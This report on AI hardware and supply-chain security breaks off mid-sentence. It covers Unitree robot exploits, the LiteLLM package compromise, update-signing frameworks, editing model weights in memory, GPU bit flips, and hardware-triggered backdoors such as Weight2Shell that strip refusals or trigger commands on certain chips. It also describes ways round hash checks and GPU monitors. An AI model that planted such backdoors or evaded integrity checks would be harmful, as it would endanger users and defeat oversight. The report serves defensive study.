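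On 29 September Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon, according to IEEE Spectrum. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not fixed the vulnerability. In the meantime, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep the robots on an isolated network.

Unitree may be no more careless than other robot makers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called the G1's security the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists it as having no built-in secrets, but they had themselves found a second key, shared across the fleet, that protected configuration files. If the G1 is better than most, other robots probably have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

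Unitree handled the next report better. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes two new ways to gain root access on the G1, which Olivier Laflamme disclosed in August 2026. One used the chatbot's document store, itself a model artifact. The chatbot accepted "knowledge" files with almost no check on their names, so an attacker on the robot's network could write a file anywhere on the robot, including a folder whose contents another program would run.

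The other route started over Bluetooth. By then each robot had its own key, which it sent only in encrypted form, but Unitree's cloud service would decrypt the key for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Laflamme tested the attack on two robots in one room. He wrote that an attacker could also swap or backdoor the image-recognition models, or switch off collision detection on the roughly 90-pound robot. He did not demonstrate a changed model.

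Unitree added the missing ownership check to its cloud service within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. On 28 August, The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the flaws inside the robot (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026), and owners could still obtain their own robot's key. A reseller who had owned a robot might therefore still have its key after selling it, if the key doesn't change with the owner.

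### Packages that anyone could forge

Attackers who used the Bluetooth flaw bypassed the update system. Makris later found that updates could also be forged. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes how Unitree encrypted its update packages with a key that also decrypts them. The robot has to decrypt each package, so its update program contains the data needed to build the key. Anyone who extracts that data can decrypt a genuine package, change its contents and encrypt it again.

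Encryption of this kind can keep a file secret only while the key stays secret, and it can't show who made the file. The package also contained a hash, but a forger can compute a new one. A digital signature, which AHA! recommended, would have prevented the forgery because the robot would hold only the public key.

The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's current products as of 26 February 2026. Someone with access to a robot, such as a repair shop or second-hand dealer, could use a forged package to overwrite its whole operating system, destroy it or install a backdoor that survives later updates. But NIST, which keeps the US government's database of software flaws, noted that there was no publicly documented way to insert a forged package without the owner's knowledge. Getting a forged package onto a fleet is harder than making one, because the attacker would also have to take over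 the update server, intercept its traffic or break into each robot.

Makris and AHA! published the flaw and a tool that exploits it without first warning Unitree, citing the company's past hostility to such reports. That is hard to defend from the owners' point of view, because they had no chance to install a fix before the tool became public.

### What holding the device adds

Better signatures would have stopped the forged Unitree packages, but an attacker with physical access to the machine can also attack the chip that checks the signatures.

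Niclas Kühnapfel, Christian Werling and Hans Niklas Jacob of the Technical University of Berlin demonstrated this in December 2023 on the computer that runs Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. They used voltage glitching, cutting a chip's supply voltage for a fraction of a second. If the cut comes at the right moment during a security check, the chip can wrongly continue as if the check had succeeded. The team gained root access and could copy program code and user data from the computer. They also extracted the key it uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers. Unlike Unitree's shared key, this key was unique to one computer and did not give access to the rest of the fleet. The team did not show a car driving on an altered model.

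Starbleed, a flaw that Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published in 2020, affects FPGAs. A product maker can configure the circuits of these chips after buying them by loading a file called a bitstream, and some devices run AI models on them. According to Oesch and colleagues, Starbleed broke the secrecy and authenticity of bitstreams on two families of Xilinx chips, and the attacker needed access only to the chip's configuration interface. An attacker could read the maker's design and load an altered one that the chip would accept as genuine.

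The weakness is in the silicon, so no update can remove it. A maker that has already shipped these chips can only replace them or make the interface harder to reach. Other chip families may not have the flaw, and some newer chips can erase their keys when they detect tampering. Oesch and colleagues warn that an attacker might deliberately trigger this response to shut down a heart monitor when a patient needs it. They also point out that weights stored in separate memory need their own protection, because encrypting the bitstream does not cover them.

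Neither attack scales easily. A thief has to glitch each Tesla computer individually, whereas a single Unitree key worked on every robot.

### A malicious release with valid credentials

Cesarano and Monperrus discuss the compromise of LiteLLM, a package for calling AI services. LiteLLM usually runs on servers and developers' computers, and nobody used it to change a robot. But the attack shows how quickly a malicious release can spread through a channel that customers trust. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, published exact timings for the attack.

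The attackers first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build pipeline used. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain that the pipeline installed Trivy without specifying a version, so it installed the compromised one. The scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step and could read the passwords for PyPI and two other distribution services. On 24 March 2026 the attackers published malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

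According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 2 hours and 32 minutes passed between the upload and the quarantine, about half of it before anyone reported a problem. The malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times, though the number of affected computers may be lower because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, put the exposure at about 40 minutes, and an early count of about 47,000 downloads covered 46 minutes. PyPI's figures are better because it runs the index and gives a full timeline.

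The malware collected credentials from the computers it reached. Its targets included cloud passwords, remote-login keys, command history and cryptocurrency wallets (InfoQ, 2026). Version 1.82.7 ran the malicious code when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that version 1.82.8 ran it whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

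A mistake by the attackers exposed the malware. It kept starting copies of itself until the computer ran out of capacity, according to Trend Micro (2026). The developer Callum McMahon noticed his machine stalling, investigated with help from the AI model Claude and reported the package. PyPI received 13 reports. Without the bug, the malware could have run unnoticed for longer. A hidden change to a model's weights would not have slowed the computer, so it would not have been noticed this way.

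Attackers can also use stolen credentials to launch further attacks. The same campaign compromised Telnyx, another Python package, and the malicious release stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. If a robot maker had installed the malicious LiteLLM release on its build server, the attackers could have stolen the key that signs its firmware, though no robot maker has reported this.

#### Waiting before installing

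PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. It recommends that developers pin the exact versions and hashes of the packages they use, and wait a period such as three days before accepting a new release. Either measure would have protected a developer on 24 March.

The same delay on a robot would leave it open to known flaws for three more days. PyPI therefore suggests exempting urgent security fixes from the wait, but an attacker with valid credentials could label a malicious release as urgent. Device makers can reduce the risk by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first. This usually catches faults that show up quickly but is likely to miss a backdoor that waits for a trigger.

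#### When the pipeline itself signs the malware

Cesarano and Monperrus wrote that LiteLLM's legitimate build system had produced the March release. The maintainers' account instead points to stolen credentials, and they found no malicious code in the main source repository. The difference matters because a build record can expose an upload made with stolen credentials, but LiteLLM's publishing process did not yet give users such a record.

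LiteLLM's maintainers replaced their long-lived PyPI password with short-lived credentials tied to the build job, and planned to sign releases so that users could check where they came from. Seven months later, attackers got into the release pipeline. LiteLLM reported that on 21 October 2026 the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control. A signature or build record from that pipeline would have been genuine, so customers would have needed evidence from outside it, such as a second build on separate machines or a review of the finished package.

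### No documented case of a backdoored model in an update

The LiteLLM attackers wanted passwords, but attackers could use the same method to ship a model with a hidden fault. The security company VicOne describes a hypothetical case in *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical*. A warehouse runs 50 robots that update once a month. An attacker breaks into the robot maker's signing system and ships a model that ignores obstacles near a yellow floor marker. The robots pass every test, but one later drives into the path of a forklift.

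Neither VicOne nor the disclosures about Unitree cite a real attack of this kind, but there is good evidence for its separate parts. VicOne reports that one research team used ordinary objects, such as a coffee mug, as triggers in models that turn camera images and instructions into movement. The attack succeeded up to 97% of the time without harming normal performance. Another team found that such backdoors can survive further training. The evidence lacks a demonstration in which a backdoored model reaches a working robot through its maker's real update channel.

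The published record documents a way to forge Unitree's firmware packages but no hidden way to deliver them. It therefore does not support VicOne's claim that the flaw "closes the delivery loop" by letting forged firmware reach robots silently through the maker's channel. The packages also had no proper signature to compromise, so the flaw does not prove, as VicOne claims it does, that attackers can compromise signing systems.

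VicOne's advice is sounder. A robot could check the model's weights against a separately stored hash before installing any update. This would catch a model swapped during packaging, but not one altered earlier. VicOne also suggests monitoring the robot's decisions and raising an alarm if, for example, it suddenly starts passing half a metre closer to obstacles.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF), which researchers published in 2010, is an open design for update systems that limits the damage when an attacker steals some of the keys. A simple update system has one key that can approve anything. TUF divides that power among four roles, each of which has its own keys and signs a small file of information about the current release.

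| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role's keys alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Appoint new keys and take over the whole system |
| Targets | The hash and size of each firmware or model file | Nothing yet, because the other roles must also list the change |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Very little without the timestamp key |
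| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the latest snapshot file | Hide new updates until other signed files expire |

The maker has to sign with the timestamp key often, so it usually keeps that key on an online server, where it is easiest to steal. A thief can do less harm with it than with any of the other keys. The root keys are the most powerful, but the maker rarely needs them and can keep them offline, for example on hardware devices in separate safes.

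A robot using TUF starts with the timestamp file and follows the chain from there. It checks the signature, the expiry date and the version number, then uses the file to check the snapshot file, and the snapshot file to check the targets file. Finally it downloads the firmware and model and compares their hashes with the list. Each part of this answers one of the four failures:

- A forged package does not match any hash in the signed list.
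- A rollback shows a lower version number than one the robot has already accepted. The snapshot also stops an attacker from combining an old model list with new firmware.
- A withheld update becomes visible when the timestamp file expires, typically after a day or so. The robot then knows that it has lost contact with the maker, although it cannot tell an attack from a broken network.
- A malicious release needs keys from several roles, and TUF can require more than one signature for each role. This required number is called a threshold.

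If someone steals some of the keys, the maker can issue a new root file that replaces them. The maker has to sign the file with enough of the old root keys, which lets robots accept the change without a visit from a technician.

Expiry dates need a reliable clock, because an attacker who can set the robot's clock back can make an expired file look current. When a machine's files expire, the safest general rule is to refuse new packages, keep running the current version and warn the operator. If machines stopped instead, anyone who could block the network could shut down the fleet, and a device such as Aletheia, the offline diagnostic assistant, would stop soon after installation.

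If the Unitree robots had used The Update Framework (TUF), it would have stopped the forged packages but not the Bluetooth attack. That attack did not use the update system, and it gave the attacker enough control to remove TUF's checks unless secure boot protected them.

### Uptane in vehicles

Uptane adapts TUF to cars. A car may have dozens of control computers from different suppliers, and two cars of the same model may need different software. Someone therefore has to decide online which file each computer gets, and Uptane separates that decision from the approval of the files.

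An *image repository* lists every file the maker has approved, and the maker can sign this list with offline keys. A *director*, which runs online, receives a signed report of what each computer in the car has installed, then signs instructions for that car. The central computer installs a file only if both sources list it with the same hash. An attacker who takes over the director can choose among approved files, and might hold back an update or send files that work badly together. The attacker would also need the image repository's keys to install a file the maker never approved.

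Uptane lets the weakest computers in the car check only the director's signature, while the central computer does the full check for them. An attacker who controls both the director's key and the central computer can therefore make them accept a malicious file. A computer that runs a driving model should be powerful enough to do the full check itself.

### What a second signature is worth

Suppose a robot maker has three signing keys, and each has an independent 5% chance of being stolen during the product's life. If the robots accept an update signed with any two of the three keys, a thief needs at least two. The chance that exactly two are stolen is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%. The chance that all three are stolen is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. The total is 0.725%, about a seventh of the 5% risk with a single key.

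Keys can also get lost, for example when a hardware device breaks. If each key also has a 5% chance of being lost, the options compare as follows.

| Rule | Thief can sign | Maker can no longer sign |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| Three of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Requiring all three signatures protects best against key theft, but it leaves the maker with about a one-in-seven chance of locking itself out of its own fleet. Requiring two of the three protects better than a single key against both theft and lockout.

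These figures assume that the thefts are independent. If the maker keeps all three keys on one server with a 5% chance of a break-in, a thief who breaks in gets all three, and the risk is back to 5%. Even a small shared weakness removes much of the gain. If the keys are stored separately but there is also a 2% chance that one event, such as a dishonest administrator's theft, exposes all three, the risk is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%. LiteLLM's publishing passwords had the same weakness in March.

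Separate keys do not help either if every signer approves the same bad file. In an attack like the one on LiteLLM in October, three engineers could each receive the malicious package from the build server, see that it came from the right place, and sign it. A second signature adds most when the second signer has done an independent check. That signer could, for example, rebuild a robot's firmware on another machine or repeat the conversion and compression steps for its model.

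## Weights changed in memory after verification: the Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstration

A release's signatures cover only the stored file, no matter how many people sign it. The clinic box runs the model from a copy of the weights in its main memory or GPU memory, which may stay there for weeks. If someone changes that copy, the nurse gets answers from a model nobody signed, even though the file on disk still matches its signature.

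Security engineers describe this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. In October 2026 the firmware security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, showed what an attacker could do with it. Eclypsium's report, as quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls it an "integrity gap" between the artifact a machine loaded and the state that produces its answers. Besides the weights, the gap covers adapters, standing instructions and the working data of a conversation, which also sit in memory, where a sufficiently privileged component can alter them.

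### Two altered answers

CNN was the first to publish the research, on 29 October, in Lyngaas (2026), *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. In one test, the researchers remotely changed a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In the other, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. 何 (2026), in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, reports that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users notice nothing. Kalaycı (2026), in *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir*, writes that the predicted probability of an invasion rose considerably. Neither account gives the probabilities before and after, which would help show how finely the researchers could control the model.

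The researchers used an NVIDIA computing platform. Kalaycı reports that certain protective settings must be off and that an attacker needs access to one of two small computers inside a server. One is the data processing unit (DPU), which takes over networking and encryption from the main processor. The other is the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators monitor and restart the server remotely.

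An attacker who controls the DPU can read and change code and data in the server's memory. Devices such as network cards normally have this ability, called direct memory access, because copying data through the main processor would be slow. The server's operating system takes no part in individual transfers, so security software running on it may detect nothing unusual. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own summary, says that the compromise was not visible to traditional security controls.

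*bootkit in front of a bootkit*, a talk by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, describes one way to take over a DPU. Lyakhov's team bypassed secure boot on NVIDIA's BlueField 3 and installed a bootkit, a malicious program that starts before the operating system. They then used the DPU to attack the host server's memory. Secure boot on the server would not have helped, because the server's own start-up files were intact.

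The DPU is one of several routes. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's list of what controls a running model: software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. The easiest target is the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers. Eclypsium also warns that a subtle change could make a code-writing model choose an unsafe component or weaken a program's security checks.

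An attacker could realistically gain access to the BMC on many servers. NVIDIA's security team examined a widely used BMC firmware package without its source code and found 18 vulnerabilities. In August 2026, the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from makers including HPE, Dell and Lenovo. Its scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The exposed BMCs aren't necessarily vulnerable, and most of the servers they manage probably don't run AI models.

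### NVIDIA's reply

According to 何, an NVIDIA spokesperson responded that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block these paths. This is consistent with the demonstration, which needed those protections to be off, so the disagreement is about how often owners leave them off.

The main protection against a hostile device is the IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which parts of memory each device may reach. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that the default BIOS settings, which control a machine's start-up, leave the IOMMU disabled. NVIDIA's answer is therefore fair for a well-run data centre but less reassuring for a small company that has never checked its BIOS settings.

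Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. Eclypsium offers firmware monitoring for AI servers, and its *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) advertises a database of more than 15 million known good firmware images to compare against. The company also belongs to NVIDIA's Inception programme for start-ups. NVIDIA has announced a new security platform meant to guard against hardware attacks. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and judged them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review is the best outside support, though it is weaker evidence than repeating the attack would be.

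Eclypsium says the scenario is not specific to NVIDIA, which is plausible because servers from many makers have management controllers and devices with direct memory access. But the researchers demonstrated the attack on only one maker's platform, and another platform's default settings might have stopped it.

### Changing one answer and leaving the rest

Someone can edit a model with billions of weights and change only what it advises about chest pain. One known technique for this is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which researchers published in 2022. Their best-known edit made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

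A layer of a model takes a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text so far, and multiplies it by a table of weights *W*. ROME adds a second table to *W*, built from two lists of numbers *u* and *v*. The new output is

*W′x* = *Wx* + (*v·x*) *u*

The quantity *v·x* measures how closely the input matches a pattern the attacker has chosen, and *u* is the change the attacker wants to make to the layer's output. For text about chest pain, *v·x* might be close to 1, so the output changes by almost all of *u*. For text about a sprained ankle, *v·x* might be 0.01, so the output barely changes.

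The edit is also compact, since the two lists that describe the change have only 4,096 numbers between them, while a table with 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns holds about 4.2 million weights. An attacker with the same open-weight model could work out the lists in advance on another computer. That could explain how an attack can take less than a minute, though Eclypsium may have altered the weights in some other way.

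In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) describe a ROME attack they ran on a model in GPU memory at Stealthium, a company that sells GPU monitoring. A malicious Python module rewrote the weights and corrupted the model's answers. The attack needed only malicious code in the software that ran the model, not compromised firmware. A compromised package like LiteLLM could deliver that code.

ROME works best on simple facts, such as which city a landmark is in. A triage rating depends on many symptoms, so an edit meant for chest pain might also change the ratings for heartburn or a cracked rib. A nurse might notice these side effects, so an attacker would have to test for them.

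### Flipping bits in graphics memory

Some attacks change memory without writing to it. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, with the bits arranged in rows. If a program activates one row many times in quick succession, the interference can flip bits in neighboring rows, which is called the Rowhammer effect. Researchers had studied it for years in ordinary computer memory before a University of Toronto team produced it on an NVIDIA GPU in 2025, in an attack they called GPUHammer.

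GPU memory is harder to attack because it responds more slowly and refreshes its charges more often. The Toronto team worked out how NVIDIA's cards arrange addresses in memory and then ran many accesses in parallel, reaching up to 620,000 activations in each refresh period. iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack* reports that the team caused eight bit flips, spread over four memory banks, on an RTX A6000 card with 48 GB of memory. With so few flips, an attacker has to get an important weight stored at one of those locations to do harm.

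A single flip was nevertheless enough to cut a model's accuracy from 80% to under 1%, according to Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards*. The way computers store numbers explains why. A common 16-bit format has one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *E* and ten for a fraction *F*. For ordinary values, the size of the number is

2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *F*/1024)

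A weight of 0.5 has an *E* of 14 (01110 in binary) and an *F* of 0, which gives 2^(−1). Flipping the top exponent bit, which is worth 16, from 0 to 1 raises *E* to 30 and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768.

| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top exponent bit | 32,768 |

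Suppose the weight belongs to a unit that adds up 4,000 inputs, each normally contributing about 0.05. Even if all the contributions had the same sign, they would total about 200. After the flip, the damaged weight alone contributes about 3,277, far more than the rest combined, and later layers then work from a meaningless number. Almost all trained weights are smaller than 2, so their top exponent bit is 0 and flipping it nearly always makes the weight vastly larger.

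Compression reduces the danger somewhat. A quantised model might store each weight as a whole number from 0 to 15, which a flipped bit can change by at most 8. But many formats also store a 16-bit scale factor for each block of, say, 32 weights, and flipping the top exponent bit of that factor multiplies the whole block by 65,536. Only one of the block's 144 bits is this dangerous, compared with one in 16 in the uncompressed format, so random flips would hit such a bit about nine times less often.

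#### Error-correcting memory

TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC) after the Toronto team's demonstration. ECC stores a few extra check bits with each group of data bits. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit per group and detect two, so it would undo the single flip that ruined the model. Another defence, which refreshes memory rows that seem to be under attack, did not stop GPUHammer. NVIDIA added that the risk varies with the memory chips, the card's design and its settings.

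ECC takes up some memory and slows the card a little, and some cheaper cards do not offer it. It also does not protect against the method Eclypsium demonstrated. When a device or program writes a new weight, the memory system computes new check bits to match, so ECC detects no error.

Schneier reports that in 2026 two research teams used bit flips in GPU memory to gain full control of the host computer's memory. Both attacked cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation with the IOMMU disabled. This is more worrying than a loss of accuracy, because an attacker who controls the host's memory could make a careful edit that nobody notices, whereas a model whose accuracy falls below 1% gives obviously bad answers and someone will soon switch it off.

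### From a server to a clinic

A clinic box would probably have no DPU, which is mainly a data-centre part. Some small servers have a BMC, and the clinic company could disable it or keep it off the clinic's network. Aletheia's ordinary laptops would normally have neither.

An IT contractor with the administrator password doesn't need a DPU. He controls the operating system, so he can install a driver that changes another program's memory, or add a module like Stealthium's to the software that runs the model. A clinic is therefore fully exposed to the gap between checking the weights and using them, even though the DPU route mostly doesn't apply there. Physical access could also be enough on some machines. Certain expansion ports allow direct memory access, so if the IOMMU is off, a visitor to an unlocked back office could plug in a device that changes the weights.

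Bit-flip attacks apply in part to customer devices. The A6000 is a workstation card that could plausibly sit in a back-office server. But the attacker has to run a program on the same GPU, which is easier on a cloud machine that several customers share than on a server that runs only one company's software. Malware without administrator rights would have the most reason to try the attack.

If the clinic box checks nothing when it starts, the contractor has little reason to edit memory, because replacing the model file is easier and the change lasts after a restart. Editing memory becomes attractive once the company has added signatures and secure boot. The edit disappears when the box restarts and loads the genuine file, so the attacker has to repeat it or leave behind a program that does so, perhaps in firmware delivered through a forged update.

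The same property makes an incident hard to investigate. Suppose a nurse reports a strange rating for chest pain and a technician restarts the box, as technicians often do. The model now gives the right answer and every hash matches, but the restart has erased the only evidence. The company would do better to tell clinics to disconnect a suspect box from the network and leave it running until someone has copied its memory.

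### Restricting access to memory

Turning on the IOMMU is the first step, because it can block a hostile device before the device changes anything. The clinic company can do this on every box before shipping and protect the start-up settings with a password. The IOMMU does not restrict the operating system, which decides what each device may reach, so it would stop a visitor with a plug-in device but not the contractor.

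Protecting the model from the operating system takes stronger hardware. NVIDIA offers GPU confidential computing on some of its processors. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that it protects the secrecy and integrity of data and computation inside trusted areas of both the main processor and the GPU. AI programs can run on it unmodified, but the drivers beneath them need substantial changes and the GPU needs dedicated hardware, which a small clinic box is unlikely to have. This general kind of memory protection also has limits. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the attack replays old encrypted data to Intel and AMD processors.

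### Hashing the weights again while the model runs

A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so a hash of the copy in memory should stay the same. The box could compute this hash regularly and compare it with the value from start-up. Hashing a model the size of Aletheia's takes about a second, so doing it every ten minutes would use less than 0.2% of one processor core's time.

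The box could also check a random sample of the weights more often. Splitting the model into 8,192-byte blocks, as in Sentry, gives about 236,000 blocks, and hashing 1,000 of them takes about four milliseconds. If an attacker's edit changed 0.5% of the blocks, the chance of missing every changed block would be 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. A single flipped bit changes one block, which the same sample would find only 0.4% of the time. Sampling is therefore suited to detecting edits that touch a whole layer, but bit flips need ECC or a full pass.

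An attacker can try to avoid both by altering the weights only briefly. If the box checks everything every ten minutes and the altered weights stay in place for one minute, the check has about a one in ten chance of catching them. One minute might be enough to harm one patient, though the attacker would need to know when that patient was at the desk.

A worse problem is that the hashing program runs on the same machine, so the contractor could stop it or make it report the old value. Running it inside a trusted execution environment would help if it could read the model's real memory from there. Hashing also can't cover the data of a conversation in progress, which changes with every word.

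### Questions with known answers

Canary cases work without access to the model's memory, and any sensible set would expose a bit flip that had reduced the model's output to nonsense. Targeted edits are harder to find. A canary about chest pain might have caught Eclypsium's altered medical advice, but few operators would think to test their model regularly with questions about Taiwan.

A triage box has a narrow job, so the company could write several test cases for each dangerous complaint, such as chest pain, signs of a stroke or a stiff neck with fever, and vary the wording so that an attacker could not easily recognise them. Besides comparing the answers, it could compare the scores the model computes for "urgent" and "routine" before it outputs one of them. In the ROME formula, *v·x* is rarely zero, so an edit aimed at chest pain will probably shift the scores for a sprained ankle very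 slightly, even if the final rating stays the same.

Small rounding differences also occur on a GPU without tampering. The company would have to measure this normal variation first and raise an alarm only when a difference exceeds it. A careful edit might stay below that level on every test case. The comparison should run on the company's server, since the contractor could edit a list of expected scores stored on the device. This check therefore can't be used on a device that never goes online.

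### Watching the graphics processor

Stojaczyk and Tinoco argue that ordinary security tools miss edits like theirs because the tools monitor the main processor, while the change happens on the GPU. Their sensor records each program the GPU runs and traces it back to the Python code that started it. It detected the ROME attack in their lab. They are also working on a way to detect the change in the weights together with the code responsible, which would show an investigator where the intruder got in.

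This suits the malicious-module case well because answering questions doesn't require a model to run code that rewrites its weights. But if a compromised DPU writes directly to memory, the GPU runs no extra program for the sensor to trace. The contractor could also switch the sensor off, unless a missing report triggers an alarm on the company's server.

NVIDIA's DOCA Argus service runs on BlueField processors, separate from the host, and inspects the memory of running AI programs from there, so malware on the host can't simply shut it down. This is a real improvement for a server whose main risk is a compromised operating system. But it doesn't protect against someone who has taken over the BlueField processor, as Lyakhov's team did, because that person would control both the monitor and a route into the server's memory.

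## Backdoors that act only on certain hardware: Weight2Shell and HAMLOCK

Hashing the weights in memory would catch an edit made after loading, but it would not detect a backdoor that was already in the file the company signed and that acts only on a particular kind of chip. In November 2026 the security company CertiK demonstrated such a backdoor in an open-weight language model and called it Weight2Shell.

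### One greeting, two machines

In *Weight2Shell* (2026), CertiK's researchers typed a greeting into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can run commands on the user's computer. When the model behind Codex ran on a Mac, the Calculator app opened. When it ran on a remote server with an NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, Codex returned the greeting. According to the paper, the weight files on the two machines had matching hashes, the model contained no check of the device's name, and Codex had permission to run a local command both times. The researchers used Calculator as a harmless stand-in for any command Codex was allowed to run.

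The model in this experiment was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba. An earlier experiment used its larger relative, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and 20 prompts that the original model refused to answer on either machine. CertiK altered the weights so that the refusals would disappear on the A100 and stay on the Mac. Antipov (2026), in *Apple и NVIDIA по-разному считают одни и те же числа*, reports how many replies contained a refusal:

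| Model and prompts | Mac | NVIDIA A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 20 prompts | 20 | 20 |
| Altered model, same 20 prompts | 20 | 0 |
| Altered model, 18 further prompts | 17 | 0 |

The samples are small, but a split of 17 to 0 is far too wide to be chance. The scoring is a bigger limitation, because it detected only standard refusal phrases. A reply without one could still be evasive or useless, so the counts are evidence that the refusals stopped, but not that the model gave harmful help. Antipov describes the outcome of the tool call but gives no success rate. He says the difference between the machines persisted when CertiK switched to two other inference programs, MLX-LM and vLLM.

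The bad behaviour appeared on the A100 in one experiment and on the Mac in the other, so a company can't rely on testing a model on only one of these machines.

### Why the chip matters at all

Two chips can get different results from the same weights for the same reason that two training runs do: the order of addition affects the rounding. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, which means that it cannot represent every whole number above 2^24 (16,777,216). The computer rounds 2^24 + 1 back down to 2^24. As a result,

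(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

although the two lines are equal on paper. A model adds up long lists of numbers at every step, and each kind of chip groups the additions in whatever way suits its circuits. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, had two NVIDIA chips work out a sum whose exact value is 1. The A100 returned about 0.99999994 and the newer H100 about 0.99999905.

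Such errors rarely matter, because a model's preferred answer usually scores well above the next one. Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that one chosen picture lay almost exactly on the border between two labels, where the rounding error determined the result. They report success rates above 94% for every pair of NVIDIA devices and every model, except for one pair that calculated identically on one of the models. The altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack also worked with 32-bit numbers, although earlier research had suggested higher precision as a remedy. It became ineffective with more than four chosen pictures.

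Weight2Shell relies on a different quirk, which is that some combinations of chip and software replace subnormal numbers with zero. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format Qwen's weights use, subnormal numbers are nonzero numbers closer to zero than 2^−126. CertiK doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2^−130 on both machines. The A100 gave the correct result every time, and the Mac gave zero every time.

The correct result is about 10^−39, which a later step can scale up, but multiplying zero always gives zero. Language models contain many "gates", numbers that control how much of a signal passes through. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) explains that CertiK trained a gate whose value survives on the A100 but becomes zero on the Mac. In the refusal experiment, the gate removed the model's refusals on the A100. In the Calculator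 experiment, CertiK first taught the model to request the tool, then trained the gate to suppress that request. On the Mac, the gate was zero and did not suppress the request.

### Rounding differences across many chips

CertiK compared one Mac with one type of NVIDIA processor. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) had already shown in June that an attacker can target many more platforms, including NVIDIA's graphics processors, Google's AI chips and processors from Amazon and Alibaba. Its backdoor uses ordinary rounding differences between platforms and, unlike the one in the image classifiers, needs no particular input. One adapter amplifies these differences into a stable signal inside the model, and a second uses that signal to control what the model writes.

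Given identical prompts, the altered Qwen3 model was three times as likely to write code with a security hole on the target platform as on other platforms. Its scores on two standard benchmarks were similar on all platforms. In a second test, the model added to its replies an invisible token that revealed which platform it was running on.

The attacker needs access to the target hardware and to at least one other platform for comparison. If the target is a product on sale, as the clinic boxes are, the attacker can buy one.

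However, Loose and colleagues note that any change to the weights can alter the rounding pattern and erase the signal they want to amplify. The clinic company merges its own triage adapter into the base model and compresses the result, so it would probably break a backdoor of this kind in the base model without knowing it was there. An attacker would do better to alter the finished file, for example on the company's build server.

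### HAMLOCK: half in the weights, half in the chip

Those attacks rely on how an untampered chip rounds numbers. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) assumes a malicious chip. The attacker works for the company that designs or manufactures the chip, or controls the software that prepares a model to run on it. The attacker can read and change the model's weights and has a handful of normal inputs to calibrate the attack.

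HAMLOCK applies to custom chips for small devices. Amgain and colleagues exclude commercial graphics processors and ordinary computer processors. Their threat model therefore probably doesn't cover the clinic box, but it could cover a car's traffic-sign camera with its own AI chip. The customer may send the malicious manufacturer an already altered model downloaded from a public hub, or a clean model the customer trained, which the manufacturer then alters.

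The attack has three steps:

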